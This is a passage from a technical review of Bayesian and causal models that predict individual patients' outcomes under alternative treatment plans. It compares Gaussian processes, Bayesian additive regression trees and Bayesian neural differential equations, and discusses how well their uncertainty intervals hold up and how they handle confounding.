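To predict outcomes under different treatment plans, Schulam and Saria built a Gaussian process into a model of everything in the record. Each event has a time $t$ and may include a measurement $y$, a treatment $a$, or both. Indicators $z_y$ and $z_a$ record which. The rate at which events of each kind occur, given the history, is

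$$\underbrace{\lambda(t)\,p(z_y,z_a\mid t)}_{\text{events}}\;\underbrace{p(y\mid t,z_y)}_{\text{outcome}}\;\underbrace{p(a\mid y,t,z_a)}_{\text{treatment}}.$$

The Gaussian process is the outcome factor, and past treatments shift its mean. For one patient followed until time $\tau$, the *adjusted* log-likelihood is

$$\sum_j\log p(y_j\mid t_j,z_{yj})+\sum_j\log\big[\lambda(t_j)\,p(a_j,z_{yj},z_{aj}\mid t_j,y_j)\big]-\int_0^\tau\lambda(s)\,ds.$$

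The first sum measures how well the curve fits the outcomes. The second measures how well the model explains the timing and choice of events, and the integral accounts for the periods without events.

Besides consistency, the method assumes that once the history is known, neither the timing of events nor the choice of treatment depends on future potential outcomes. This extends the assumption of no unmeasured confounding to continuous time. The method also assumes, as described earlier, that a test's timing carries no extra information about its result.

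If the event and treatment factors have their own parameters, as Schulam and Saria assume for their hospital data, the last two terms do not affect the fitted curve. The adjustment then consists of fitting the outcomes *given* the treatments patients received. Their conventional comparison model had the same form but averaged over future treatments, so its predictions reflected how doctors in the training data chose treatments.

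Their simulation followed a marker of health for 24 hours in three types of patient: declining, declining and then stabilising, and stable. Each treatment raised the marker for two hours. Policy A treated patients more often when their recent readings were low, and policy B when they were high. Policy C depended on the patient's type, which was not in the record. The models had to use the first 12 hours to identify patients at risk, meaning those whose marker would end below zero without further treatment. The table gives the chance that a model ranked a random patient at risk above a random patient not at risk.

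| Policy in the training data | Conventional model | Counterfactual model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.853 | 0.872 |
| B | 0.832 | 0.872 |
| C | 0.806 | 0.829 |

The counterfactual model still did better under policy C, although its scores had become unstable. Both models had an advantage because they shared the simulator's general form. The risk scores used only the predicted mean, so the experiment did not test the intervals.

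The second experiment used the records of 428 intensive-care patients in Boston with signs of kidney failure. The patients had an average of 34 creatinine measurements each and received up to three types of dialysis. Schulam and Saria trained a mixture of three Gaussian processes, each with its own response to dialysis, on 300 patients and tested it on 78. The average error in predicting creatinine was 0.39 over the first 24 hours and 0.62 over the next 24. Leaving out the effects of treatment increased these errors by 0.07 and 0.09, and using one Gaussian process instead of three increased them by 0.04 and 0.03.

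These errors all concern treatments the patients received. The model also predicted that one patient who was improving on daily dialysis would have stopped improving without it, and that an untreated patient would have improved with it. Both predictions are plausible, but nobody could check them.

### What a single fit does to the intervals

Schulam and Saria fitted the parameters by maximum likelihood, which gives each one a single value instead of a posterior distribution. The intervals reflect uncertainty about the patient's own curve, but they are calculated as if the covariance function and the effects of dialysis were known. They therefore include outcome uncertainty but not parameter uncertainty.

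Treatment changes only the mean of each Gaussian process, and the mean does not affect the variance. So within one component of the mixture, the interval is equally wide for every treatment plan, even one that almost nobody in the records followed.

The plotted intervals also use only the most probable component. Suppose a patient has a 60% chance of belonging to a group whose creatinine will be around 2 and a 40% chance of belonging to one where it will be around 4, both with a standard deviation of 0.5. The 95% interval for the first group runs from 1 to 3 but has only about a 58% chance of containing this patient's outcome, while the full mixture would show both possibilities.

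### Two models of the response to treatment

In *A Bayesian Nonparametric Approach for Estimating Individualized Treatment-Response Curves*, Xu, Xu and Saria (2016) computed a full posterior by Markov chain Monte Carlo. Their model is the sum of three parts: the course of the disease without treatment, a response curve for each treatment given so far, and noise. A response curve rises to a peak or falls to a low, then settles at a new level. Five parameters set its shape for each patient and treatment. The prior sorts patients into groups without fixing the number of groups, and lets patients within a group differ. A patient with few measurements gets a curve close to the average, and the curve becomes more individual as data arrive.

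The width of the interval can depend on the treatment plan because the response curves are uncertain. If the drop in creatinine from one dialysis session is uncertain by 0.2, three sessions with overlapping effects contribute an uncertainty of 0.6.

Xu and colleagues tested the model on 428 creatinine records from the same Boston database, probably from largely the same patients. They trained on each patient's first 50 readings and tested on the rest. The average record had only 39 readings, so at least a third of the patients cannot have contributed to the test. From the third day of the forecast on, the model predicted better than one that assumed the same response for every patient, one that shared no information between patients, and one that grouped patients but allowed no differences within a group.

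They also tested it on 231 records of fluid balance in patients receiving the diuretic furosemide, and it again predicted best. But the model missed the outcome of one patient whose kidneys failed during the forecast period. In both tests they reported prediction errors but not how often the intervals contained the outcome.

Soleimani, Subbaswamy and Saria (2017), in *Treatment-Response Models for Counterfactual Reasoning with Continuous-time, Continuous-valued Interventions*, extended the approach to treatments given continuously, such as round-the-clock dialysis. If $x(s)$ is the dose at time $s$, the response at time $t$ is

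$$\rho(t)=\int_{-\infty}^{t} x(s)\,h(t-s)\,ds,\qquad h(u)=\frac{\alpha\beta}{\beta-\alpha}\left(e^{-\alpha u}-e^{-\beta u}\right).$$

Each moment of treatment produces a small response that grows and then fades at rates set by $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and the integral sums these responses. The model also predicts several outcomes together, so it can use a fall in one waste product to help predict another.

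They tested it on six measurements from 67 patients with acute kidney injury, again from the Boston database. Among patients treated during the test period, its error in predicting seven days ahead was 15% lower than that of Bayesian additive regression trees and 8% lower than that of a recurrent neural network. The comparison was somewhat unfair to both of those models because they needed readings grouped into six-hour blocks, with gaps filled by the last value, and made longer forecasts by using their own predictions as if they were measurements.

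| Model | Treatments | Outcomes tested on patients | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Separate doses | Creatinine (428 records), fluid balance (231) | Posterior |
| Soleimani and colleagues | Separate or continuous | Six measurements (67 patients) | Single fitted values |
| Schulam and Saria | Separate doses | Creatinine (428 patients) | Single fitted values |

The most flexible treatment model therefore lacked a full posterior. *Errors-in-variables Modeling of Personalized Treatment-Response Trajectories* (2019) presents a later model of this kind, with meals as the treatment and blood glucose as the outcome, but its data cover only 13 people with about ten meals each.

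### Cost, normality and the choice of covariance

Inverting the matrix in the two formulas takes about $n^3$ operations, so ten times as many measurements take a thousand times as long. The models above use a separate matrix for each patient, and inverting one for 34 creatinine readings is quick. Computing time becomes a problem for bedside monitors, which produce 1,440 readings a day at one a minute, or for a single Gaussian process over all patients.

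Soleimani and colleagues reduce the computation with a sparse variational approximation, which summarises the curve by its values at $m$ chosen points. This takes about $nm^2$ operations, which for 1,440 readings and 50 points is about 800 times fewer than $n^3$. Computation time is therefore largely a solved problem, although using too few points can smooth over a sudden change.

The assumptions about the outcome are harder to fix. With normal errors and a normal curve, each interval is symmetrical and can include impossible values, such as negative creatinine. In *A scoping review of causal methods enabling predictions under hypothetical interventions*, Lin, Sperrin and colleagues (2020) also criticise the assumption that treatment effects add together, the reliance on priors chosen by experts, and Schulam and Saria's failure to let effects vary with patients' baseline characteristics.

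Adding treatment effects together can give wrong predictions. Suppose one dialysis session halves a patient's creatinine from 8 to 4. A second session straight afterwards would lower it to about 2, but an additive model subtracts 4 again and predicts 0. Modelling the logarithm of creatinine would fix this example and rule out negative values, but it would not help with treatments that interact in other ways.

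The choice of covariance function is the most serious of these problems for the reliability of the intervals. The exponential covariance in the lung example produces jagged curves. Replacing it with $100\,e^{-(t-t')^2/288}$, which produces smooth curves, narrows the interval at month 3 from 49–69 to 54–62, and two tests are too few to determine which covariance is right.

The same choice can also distort the estimated effect of treatment. Xu and colleagues simulated 200 patients and varied how freely the untreated curve could move. When the standard deviation of that movement was set to its true value, 0.1, the model recovered the treatment responses accurately, and it mostly did so at 0.05 and 0.5. With much larger values, or with no restriction, the model attributed part of the treatment response to the untreated curve and estimated the peaks wrongly. For real patients, they therefore used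 a strong prior that kept these movements small. This is sensible, but it means the data alone did not separate the effect of treatment from the course of the disease.

### Adding up small trees

*Bayesian additive regression trees*, or BART, need no covariance function. A decision tree asks a series of questions, such as "is the patient over 65?", and assigns a number to each final group, or leaf. BART predicts the outcome from history $H$ and plan $a$ by adding up the numbers from $J$ trees:

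$$f(H,a)=\sum_{j=1}^{J}u_j(H,a).$$

For a yes-or-no outcome, a further function converts the sum into a probability.

The prior keeps each tree small. *A flexible Bayesian g-formula for causal survival analyses with time-dependent confounding* (Chen, Hu and Li, 2024) uses the standard settings, under which a branch at depth $\delta$ splits with probability $0.95(1+\delta)^{-2}$. This probability is 95% at the top, 24% one level down and 11% two levels down, so most trees have two or three leaves. With 200 trees, the prior standard deviation of a leaf's number is 0.018, but the sum of all 200 trees has a standard deviation of 0.25.

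A computer samples the posterior by revising one tree at a time while holding the others fixed, as *Bayesian additive regression trees for evaluating treatment benefit predictors using observational data* (2026) describes. Going through all the trees many times gives thousands of ensembles, each with its own prediction for the patient. The spread of these predictions gives a credible interval for the expected outcome. For a continuous outcome, adding random noise to each prediction gives a prediction interval.

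Comparing two treatments within the same draw matters for trees too. *An Infinite BART model* (2025) subtracts the two predictions within each draw, whereas *Precision Mental Health* (2025), on treatments for depression, adds the variances of the two predictions. Suppose four draws predict a patient's blood pressure as 132, 136, 129 and 135 on a drug, and 141, 146, 137 and 144 off it. Subtracting within each draw gives differences of 9, 10, 8 and 9, with a standard deviation of 0.8. Adding the variances gives a standard deviation of 5.0, because errors shared by the two predictions no longer cancel. Adding the variances would be correct if each treatment had its own independent model.

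BART can be badly overconfident about patients unlike those in the training data. If nobody in the records is over 70, no tree can split above that age, so an 85-year-old gets the same prediction and the same interval as a 70-year-old with otherwise identical records. A Gaussian process like the one in the lung example would give a wider interval. *Bayesian Propensity Score Predictive Inference for Extending Trial Findings to Target Populations* (2026) includes simulations in which the outcome follows a straight line and the target population differs strongly from the trial's. In the worst simulation, BART's 95% intervals contained the true average outcome only 3% of the time. The intervals extended about 0.7 either side of the estimate, which was off by 1.4 on average.

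### Trees in records over time

For plans with several decisions, the forward simulation described earlier can use BART for its models. Chen and colleagues fit one ensemble to the outcome and others to the measurements that change between visits. The simulation can replace a long list of measurements with one score, the estimated probability that a patient would receive the treatment they did and remain in the study. This saves work, but the method treats the estimated score as exact, so the final interval leaves out the uncertainty in the score.

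They tested the method on 100 simulated studies of 1,000 people, in which the measurements affected each other and the outcome in strongly nonlinear ways. These are the typical errors in the estimated risk when 20% of patients dropped out:

| Method | First period | Fifth period |
|---|---|---|
| BART, three versions | 0.024–0.037 | 0.076–0.091 |
| G-formula with ordinary regressions | 0.018 | 0.321 |
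| Best of three other methods | 0.012 | 0.143 |

BART was less accurate than the other methods at first but clearly more accurate by the fifth period, after errors in the simpler regressions had accumulated. The simulation was designed to be hard for those regressions, so BART's advantage would probably be smaller in many real studies.

Chen and colleagues also analysed 20,377 hospital patients in Connecticut with severely raised blood pressure. Under every method, starting treatment immediately had the highest estimated chance of lowering blood pressure by at least 30% within six hours. These estimates, like those of Keil and colleagues, are averages over a population.

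*A Bayesian Approach to Modelling Longitudinal Data in Electronic Health Records* (Bellot and van der Schaar, 2019) adapts tree ensembles directly to repeated measurements to predict survival in 312 patients with a liver disease. The trees can split on whether a test result is missing, which helps because doctors order fewer tests for patients they are not worried about. The model does not compare treatments, but two years into follow-up it ranked patients' survival slightly better than the best conventional model (0.894 against 0.877, where 1 is perfect).

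*Bayesian causal forests* use separate sets of trees for a patient's prognosis and for the effect of treatment. According to *Bayesian Causal Machine Learning for Cure Models* (2026), this lets the prior pull differences in treatment effects towards zero more strongly. *A hierarchical modelling approach for Bayesian Causal Forest on longitudinal data* (2025) extends the method by giving each patient their own starting level and rate of change. In simulations, the extended model estimated outcomes and treatment effects better than the original, and in multiple sclerosis trials it found patterns of change in brain volume.

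*Bayesian Nonparametric Survival Regression with Time-Varying Covariates and Random Effects* (Zhang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that lets both treatments and their associations with risk change from visit to visit. In a registry of children with arthritis, the model was about as good as Cox regression, the standard survival model, at telling which children would have a flare. It did better on a secondary score that measures the accuracy of the predicted probabilities. Accurate probabilities matter more than correctly ranking patients by risk when choosing a treatment by its risks.

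## How can neural networks give a posterior over treatment outcomes?

A neural network can learn from the records how to summarise months of irregular measurements, whereas a tree ensemble usually needs somebody to choose the summary and a Gaussian process needs a covariance function. But a neural network has thousands of parameters, so the posterior over them is hard to compute, and most networks that compare treatment plans give only an expected outcome.

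### From averages to simulated patients

Many of these networks are recurrent. They process a record one time step at a time and carry forward a *hidden state*, a short list of numbers that summarises the history so far. Recurrent marginal structural networks (2018) estimate how likely each patient was to receive the treatment they did, and give more weight to patients whose treatment was unlikely. In the weighted data, treatment no longer depends on the measured confounders. The counterfactual recurrent network (2020) instead learns a hidden state that carries no information about which treatment comes next. The Causal Transformer (2022) has the same aim but uses a transformer, a network that can relate events far apart in a record.

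All three need measurements at regular intervals. Seedat, Imrie and colleagues (2022), in *Continuous-Time Modeling of Counterfactual Outcomes Using Neural Controlled Differential Equations*, introduced TE-CDE, a network that doesn't have this restriction and whose hidden state changes continuously. They tested it on simulated cancer patients who were measured at irregular intervals, more often during treatment. Its typical error in predicting tumour volume was about 14 cm³, compared with 18 cm³ for the counterfactual recurrent network and 35 cm³ for the recurrent marginal structural network.

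*G-Net* (2020) presents a recurrent network that gives more than an average. It carries out the g-formula's forward simulation, so its simulated outcomes form a distribution. But every simulation uses the same fitted parameters. In the kidney example, this is like using only the first of the five parameter draws and simulating all the patients from it. The result includes outcome uncertainty but not parameter uncertainty. *G-Transformer* (2024), which does the same with a transformer, acknowledges the same limitation. (The pretrained network in *Causal Longitudinal Prior-Fitted Networks for Counterfactual Outcome Prediction* leaves out more, because its standard procedure replaces each intermediate outcome with its mean.)

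To account for uncertainty in the parameters, *G-Net* proposes drawing new ones from the posterior before simulating each patient, as Keil and colleagues did with simpler regressions. This takes a great deal of computation for a neural network, so the paper suggests approximating the draws with dropout, which takes little computation.

### Dropout as a substitute for a posterior

Dropout began as a way to stop networks from overfitting. Each training step switches off a random selection of the network's units, perhaps 10%, so that the network cannot depend too heavily on any one. All the units normally stay on for predictions, but *Monte Carlo dropout* keeps switching some off (*Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks*, 2022). Each random pattern of switched-off units, or *mask*, gives a slightly different prediction, and the spread of many predictions serves as a measure of parameter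 uncertainty.

A forward simulation has to use the same dropout mask at every step, because the mask represents one hypothesis about how the disease behaves. Suppose each of ten steps has a parameter error of 1 unit. If the same error repeats at every step, the total is 10 units. Drawing a new mask at each step would make the errors independent, so they would partly cancel and typically total only 3.2 units.

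*Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks with Bernoulli Approximate Variational Inference* (2015) provides the theoretical case for the method. It shows that training with dropout amounts to fitting an approximate posterior in which each of the network's weights is either at its fitted value or at zero.

Dropout gives a strange form of posterior. Suppose a model has a single weight, the effect of a drug on blood pressure, with a fitted value of 10 mmHg, and dropout sets it to zero 10% of the time. The model then predicts an effect of 10 in 90% of draws and 0 in the rest. The standard deviation is 3 whether the model was fitted to 100 patients or 100,000, although the true posterior would be about 30 times narrower with the larger sample. If the real effect is 9.8, the model gives that value a probability of zero.

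*Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* (Le Folgoc, Baltatzis et al., 2021) demonstrates the problem on a model with ten weights, small enough to calculate the true posterior. Dropout gave $2^{10}=1{,}024$ possible models, none of which had generated the data, and their positions were unrelated to the model's real uncertainty. On a standard measure of how far an approximation is from the true posterior, dropout scored infinity, while approximations based on normal distributions scored between 0.8 and 4.2.

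The infinite score is less serious than it sounds, because any finite collection of models would get it, however closely they were packed around the truth. A large network also has so many masks that the gaps between their predictions may not matter. The dependence on the dropout rate is more troubling for a doctor who has to rely on the interval. Le Folgoc and colleagues point out that the user chooses this rate, typically to make predictions accurate, and that a rate of zero would remove the uncertainty.

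### Fitting a distribution instead of a number

Dropout is a crude case of a general method, *variational inference*. The programmer chooses a family of distributions that are easy to sample from, and the computer searches the family for the member $q(\omega)$ closest to the posterior. It cannot measure the distance directly, because the posterior is unknown. But it can calculate a quantity that rises as the distance falls, the *evidence lower bound*:

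$$\log p(\mathcal D)\;\ge\;E_q\big[\log p(\mathcal D\mid\omega)\big]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(\omega)\,\|\,p(\omega)\big).$$

The first term on the right is high if parameters drawn from $q$ explain the data well. The second is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a measure of how much $q$ differs from the prior. The difference between the two sides is the divergence of $q$ from the true posterior, so maximising the right side brings $q$ as close to the posterior as the family allows.

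Suppose a parameter has two possible values, equally likely beforehand, and the recorded outcomes have a probability of 0.2 under the first value and 0.1 under the second. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3, so the second value remains possible even though the first fits the data better.

| Probabilities in $q$ | Average log-likelihood | Divergence from prior | Lower bound |
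|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 (best fit only) | −1.61 | 0.69 | −2.30 |
| 1/2 and 1/2 (the prior) | −1.96 | 0 | −1.96 |
| 2/3 and 1/3 (the posterior) | −1.84 | 0.06 | −1.90 |

The best fit has the highest likelihood but the lowest bound. The posterior reaches the maximum, $\log 0.15\approx-1.90$.

How well this works for a network depends on the family of distributions chosen. A common choice gives every weight its own independent normal distribution. Le Folgoc and colleagues note that this tends to understate uncertainty because it ignores how the weights vary together. A more flexible family should do better if a computer can still sample from it.

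### The Bayesian neural controlled differential equation

The model by Hess and colleagues (published in 2023, presented at ICLR 2024) uses such a family. It has the same basic structure as TE-CDE, with an *encoder* that summarises the patient's history and a *decoder* that applies the treatment plan. Unlike TE-CDE, it treats the weights of both networks as uncertain.

The encoder's hidden state $Z_t$ changes whenever the patient's data change. If $Y_t$ is the outcome so far, $X_t$ the other measurements and $A_t$ the treatments, then

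$$dZ_t=f(Z_t,t\mid\omega_t)\;d[Y_t,X_t,A_t].$$

The change in the hidden state is the change in the data times a set of multipliers, which a neural network $f$ with weights $\omega_t$ calculates from the current state. Suppose that between two visits a tumour grows by 2 cm³ and the patient has one dose of chemotherapy. If the multipliers for one number in the hidden state are 0.3 for growth and −0.5 for chemotherapy, that number changes by $0.3\times2-0.5\times1=0.1$. This is a *controlled* differential equation because the data affect the hidden state throughout, whereas the starting point of an ordinary differential equation determines its whole course. Measurements can come at any time, because the computer first joins them with a smooth curve.

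The decoder starts from the final hidden state and works in the same way, except that the planned treatments drive it:

$$d\tilde Z_\tau=\tilde f(\tilde Z_\tau,\tau\mid\tilde\omega_\tau)\;da_\tau.$$

Here $\tau$ is the time since the moment of decision. To compare two plans, the doctor would run the decoder from the same hidden state once for each plan. At the end of the forecast, a last layer converts the hidden state into the mean $\mu$ and variance $\Sigma$ of a normal distribution over the potential outcome.

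The unusual part is the treatment of the weights. In most Bayesian networks each weight is one unknown number. Here each weight follows a random path over time, given by a *stochastic differential equation*:

$$d\omega_t=g(\omega_t,t)\,dt+\sigma\,dB_t.$$

The first term, the *drift*, describes how the weights tend to change, and a second neural network $g$ learns it. The second term adds random noise, whose size depends on a constant $\sigma$, the *diffusion*. Solving the equation again with new noise gives a different path, and the distribution of these paths is the approximate posterior $q$. The decoder's weights follow the same kind of equation.

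Even when $\sigma$ is fixed, the drift can reduce the spread of the weights. With a drift of $-k\omega$, which pulls the weights towards zero at rate $k$, their standard deviation settles at $\sigma/\sqrt{2k}$, which is $0.71\sigma$ for $k=1$ and $0.14\sigma$ for $k=25$. According to theoretical results that Hess and colleagues cite, a sufficiently flexible drift network can approximate any posterior as closely as desired, although training may not find such an approximation.

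The prior is also a stochastic differential equation, with the drift fixed at $-\omega_t$ and the same $\sigma$. Sharing $\sigma$ makes the divergence between prior and posterior easy to calculate, because only the drifts differ:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\;\propto\;E_q\!\left[\int\left(\frac{g(\omega_t,t)+\omega_t}{\sigma}\right)^{2}dt\right].$$

The computer can estimate this integral while it solves the equation for the weights. With $\sigma=0.001$, as in the experiments, the prior's standard deviation settles at 0.0007, so under the prior nearly all the weights are close to zero and neither history nor treatment has much effect. The prior is mathematically convenient but doesn't represent what any doctor believes about tumours.

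Once the model is trained, a prediction takes four steps:

1. Draw a path for the encoder's weights and run the patient's history through the encoder.
2. Draw a path for the decoder's weights and run the treatment plan through the decoder.
3. Calculate $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ from the final hidden state, and draw an outcome from that normal distribution.
4. Repeat. Hess and colleagues used 100 draws of the weights.

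The variance of $\mu$ across the draws measures parameter uncertainty, and the average of $\Sigma$ measures outcome uncertainty, as in the earlier variance formula. Training took about 34 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 22 for TE-CDE, but a prediction for a new patient takes seconds.

### Is it a posterior?

In the equations Hess and colleagues give for their model, the drift of the weights depends only on the weights and the time. The weights are therefore equally uncertain for every patient at a given time, although Hess and colleagues say that they vary more for histories and treatment plans unlike those in the training data. The *predictions* can still be more uncertain for an unusual patient, just as an uncertain slope in a regression matters more far from the average. If the slope has a standard deviation of 0.1, it contributes a standard deviation of 0.1 to the prediction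 for a patient one unit from the average and 1.0 for a patient ten units away. In a neural network, though, prediction uncertainty isn't guaranteed to grow this regularly.

The other concerns the amount of data. When many patients share the same weights, the lower bound should add up the patients' log-likelihoods and subtract the divergence from the prior once. Hess and colleagues instead write the bound for a single patient, with the full divergence in it. If the training program adds up these bounds unchanged, it subtracts the divergence once per patient, and the uncertainty in the weights hardly shrinks as the number of patients grows. For example, if a weight has a normal prior with standard deviation 1 and is measured 10,000 times, each time with an error of standard deviation 1, its posterior standard deviation is 0.01. Subtracting the divergence 10,000 times would give 0.71.

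An error of this kind would make the parameter uncertainty too large, which is safer than making it too small but wasteful. One could detect it by training the model on 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 patients and checking whether the parameter uncertainty shrinks. All the tumour results come from models trained on 10,000 cases.

### A simulated lung tumour

To test the model, Hess and colleagues used a simulator of lung cancer that has become the standard benchmark for these networks. In the notation of Seedat and colleagues, the volume $V$ of a tumour changes according to

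$$\frac{dV}{dt}=\Big(\rho\log\frac{K}{V}-\beta_cC-(\alpha_rd+\beta_rd^2)+e\Big)V.$$

The first term is natural growth, which slows as the tumour approaches its maximum size $K$. The second is the effect of chemotherapy at concentration $C$, the third is the effect of radiotherapy at dose $d$, and $e$ is random noise. (Hess and colleagues print an extra 1 inside the brackets, probably left over from a version with daily steps.) A standard dose of chemotherapy gives a concentration of 5, and the average patient's $\beta_c$ is 0.028, so the dose initially shrinks the tumour at a rate of $0.028\times5=14\%$ a day. This rate halves each day as the drug leaves the body.

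The tumour's growth rate and its responses to treatment varied from patient to patient, and the networks had to infer them from the patient's history. The simulator randomly assigned patients to either weekly chemotherapy for five weeks followed by radiotherapy for another five, or both treatments together every two weeks for ten weeks. The networks received 55 days of irregular measurements and predicted the tumour's volume one to five days later. Hess and colleagues trained the networks on 10,000 cases, tested them on 10,000 patients simulated under both regimens, and averaged the results over five random seeds.

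They compared the model with TE-CDE, to which they added Monte Carlo dropout. The intervals they examined had stated probabilities of 95% to 99%.

| Measure | Bayesian model | TE-CDE with dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Almost always at least the stated probability | Often below it |
| Median width of the intervals | Narrower | Wider |
| Error of the mean prediction | Lower, also with more noise in the data | Higher |

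The advantage in coverage grew as the forecasts got longer, but coverage is also the least fair of the comparisons. TE-CDE does not estimate outcome uncertainty, so its dropout intervals are credible intervals for the expected volume, but the test scored them as prediction intervals. Surprisingly, TE-CDE's intervals contained fewer of the actual outcomes even though they were wider for the typical patient. They must have been badly centred, or wide for the wrong patients.

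Hess and colleagues also tuned the diffusion setting and the size of the drift network on separate validation data. But they took TE-CDE's dropout rate of 10% from the original paper and applied dropout only to the last layer. Tuning the dropout might have improved TE-CDE's intervals.

The researchers tried diffusion settings of 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001, and larger values generally gave more cautious predictions. They chose 0.001 because it gave the highest lower bound on the validation data for one-day forecasts, then used it for longer forecasts too. They suggest that doctors may prefer a cautious setting. But when an interval's width depends on a chosen constant, its stated probability needs to be checked against outcomes, as with dropout.

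Hess and colleagues also tested the Bayesian model on real patients, using 10,000 intensive-care records from Boston. The task was to predict diastolic blood pressure an hour ahead, given whether patients were on a ventilator or on drugs that raise blood pressure. The Bayesian model's intervals were wider than TE-CDE's in this test, and they contained the observed outcomes at very close to the stated rates. TE-CDE's intervals were far too narrow. The test checked predictions only for treatments that the patients actually received.

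In another experiment, Hess and colleagues combined real measurements from 32,673 patients with simulated treatments and outcomes. All the Bayesian intervals they reported contained every outcome in the test set, which would have had about 8,000 patients. A 95% interval should miss about 400 of 8,000 outcomes, so one that misses none is too wide, although they describe this caution as desirable. TE-CDE's intervals were even wider.

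### Deferral curves

Another test checks whether a model's uncertainty is higher for patients whose predictions have larger errors. The researcher ranks patients by the model's uncertainty, withholds the predictions for the most uncertain, and calculates the average error for the rest. A *deferral curve* plots this error against the share of patients withheld. Suppose five patients have squared errors of 1, 1, 4, 4 and 40, an average of 10. Withholding the last patient lowers the average to 2.5, whereas withholding one at random leaves it at 10 on average. The lowest possible curve comes from an *oracle* that ranks patients by their true errors.

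This compares the two networks more fairly because it needs only parameter uncertainty, which both provide. Hess and colleagues measured the error in the estimated difference between the two regimens. For their own model, the error fell as they withheld the most uncertain patients. For TE-CDE with dropout, withholding the most uncertain patients worked little better than withholding at random.

Seedat and colleagues had reported nearly the opposite. In their deferral experiment, dropout did much better than random selection and came close to the oracle. Fewer than 10% of the cases caused most of the error, and dropout identified many of them.

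The two experiments may disagree because they measured different errors. Seedat and colleagues measured errors in predicted tumour volume, while Hess and colleagues measured errors in the predicted difference between two regimens. Large tumours tend to have large errors in predicted volume, and dropout tends to produce more variation when the prediction is large. In the one-weight model, an effect of 10 has a standard deviation of 3 and an effect of 20 has one of 6. So dropout may have done well in Seedat and colleagues' experiment mainly by identifying the patients with large tumours. Tumour size is probably a poorer guide to errors in the difference between regimens. Ranking patients by predicted volume alone would have tested this explanation.

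A model can have a good deferral curve even if its intervals are wrong. For example, dividing every patient's uncertainty by ten would shrink the intervals but leave the curve unchanged, because the patients would still be ranked in the same order.

### What happens when doctors choose the treatment?

The tumour simulator assigned regimens at random, so the main experiment could not show whether the model handles confounding. Hess and colleagues say that their implementation "does not account for confounding bias" and does not guarantee unbiased estimates.

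In the kidney example, patients who took the drug at both visits lost 14% of their kidney function on average, but the average loss would be 18% if every patient took it at both visits. The Bayesian neural network learns to predict the outcome from the history and the treatments patients later received, without simulating the measurements in between. It would therefore learn the 14% figure from the kidney data, and a correctly computed posterior would become more certain of that figure as the number of patients grew. This problem would not arise if there were only one treatment decision, made straight after the recorded history, and the history contained everything that influenced the doctor.

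The counterfactual recurrent network, the Causal Transformer and TE-CDE all try to deal with confounding through *balanced representations*. They train the hidden state to predict the outcome well and the treatment badly. In TE-CDE, the quantity to minimise is

$$\text{error in predicting the outcome}\;-\;\mu\times\text{error in predicting the treatment},$$

where $\mu$ sets the trade-off. If the hidden state carries no information about treatment, then treated and untreated patients look alike, as they would in a randomised trial.

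Hess and colleagues argue against balancing. It can make estimates less variable, but it does not remove the bias from time-varying confounding, and it can add bias by discarding information. Suppose hospitals send nearly every pneumonia patient with asthma to intensive care. If the hidden state must not predict who goes there, it has to leave out asthma. But asthma also affects how patients would do at home, so a model without it gives those patients the prognosis of patients without asthma.

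To prevent this, the theory behind balancing requires that the hidden state lose no information. Seedat and colleagues argue that TE-CDE meets this requirement because a computer can solve its differential equation backwards. The argument seems too weak, because solving the equation backwards requires the patient's data as an input, so the eight numbers in the hidden state need not contain the whole history.

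The experimental results are more favourable to balancing. When Seedat and colleagues removed it from TE-CDE, errors rose in every scenario, especially when treatment depended more strongly on tumour size. Balancing could have reduced the errors by making the estimates less variable, without reducing bias. Hess and colleagues left balancing out of both networks in their main experiment but used it in both for the intensive-care data, so their method is compatible with balancing.

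They also advise care in using the model for high-stakes decisions, partly because nobody can see how it reaches its predictions. They recommend it for automated or routine tasks, such as personalising health apps.

### A model for a single treatment

*Predicting the impact of treatments over time* (De Brouwer, González Hernández and Hyland, 2022) had already used stochastic differential equations to express uncertainty about treatment outcomes. Its model, CF-ODE, handles one yes-or-no decision at a fixed time, such as whether to give fluids to a patient with low blood pressure. A recurrent network condenses the patient's history into a hidden state, which then evolves with random noise under the chosen treatment. The noise acts on the patient's state, whereas in the later model it acts on the network's weights. CF-ODE's hidden state has a single fixed value at the moment of decision, so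 the model includes no uncertainty about how to summarise the history.

De Brouwer and colleagues wanted the model's uncertainty to show where overlap fails. If doctors hardly ever treat a certain kind of patient, the model should be uncertain about that patient's outcome under treatment. They tested this on simulations of a pendulum, the heart and blood vessels, and the immune response to the Covid-19 drug dexamethasone. The table gives the typical error in the estimated treatment effect for all patients, for the half the model was most certain about, and for the half whose probability of treatment was closest to 50%.

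| Simulation | All patients | Least uncertain half | Half with treatment probability nearest 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Heart and blood vessels | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| Dexamethasone | 0.050 | 0.018 | 0.044 |

The model's uncertainty was an excellent guide for dexamethasone but no help for the effect of fluids on the heart and blood vessels, where the probability of treatment worked much better. In real records, researchers would have to estimate that probability, which would probably make it less useful. When treatment was random in the pendulum data, the probability of treatment carried no information, but the model's uncertainty still helped because some kinds of case were rare.

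Removing the noise from the model raised the pendulum error from 0.07 to 0.38, with large differences between runs. So adding uncertainty to a network can also make its average predictions more accurate, as averaging over the posterior did for simple risk scores. It also improved decisions, since treating whenever the effect was probably positive selected the right cases more reliably than treating whenever the predicted effect exceeded a threshold.

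De Brouwer and colleagues had less success modelling how much outcomes vary. Letting the network learn this variation made training unstable and more than doubled the pendulum error, so they fixed the variation in advance. They tested how well CF-ODE ranks patients by uncertainty, but not whether its 95% intervals contain 95% of outcomes.

### Work since 2024

Other models have appeared in the three years since Hess and colleagues reported their results. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimal Treatment Selection for Clinical Time Series* (2024) adapts their model to continuous doses and to forecasts at several times, whereas the original predicted only the end of the forecast period. *Generative Modeling of Clinical Time Series via Latent Stochastic Differential Equations* (2025) puts the randomness in the patient's hidden state, as CF-ODE does. According to that paper, several other models based on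 differential equations still give only point estimates. Other researchers have turned to methods that don't fit a posterior for each data set, such as the diffusion models in *Causal Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Outcome Distributions in Longitudinal Data* (2026).

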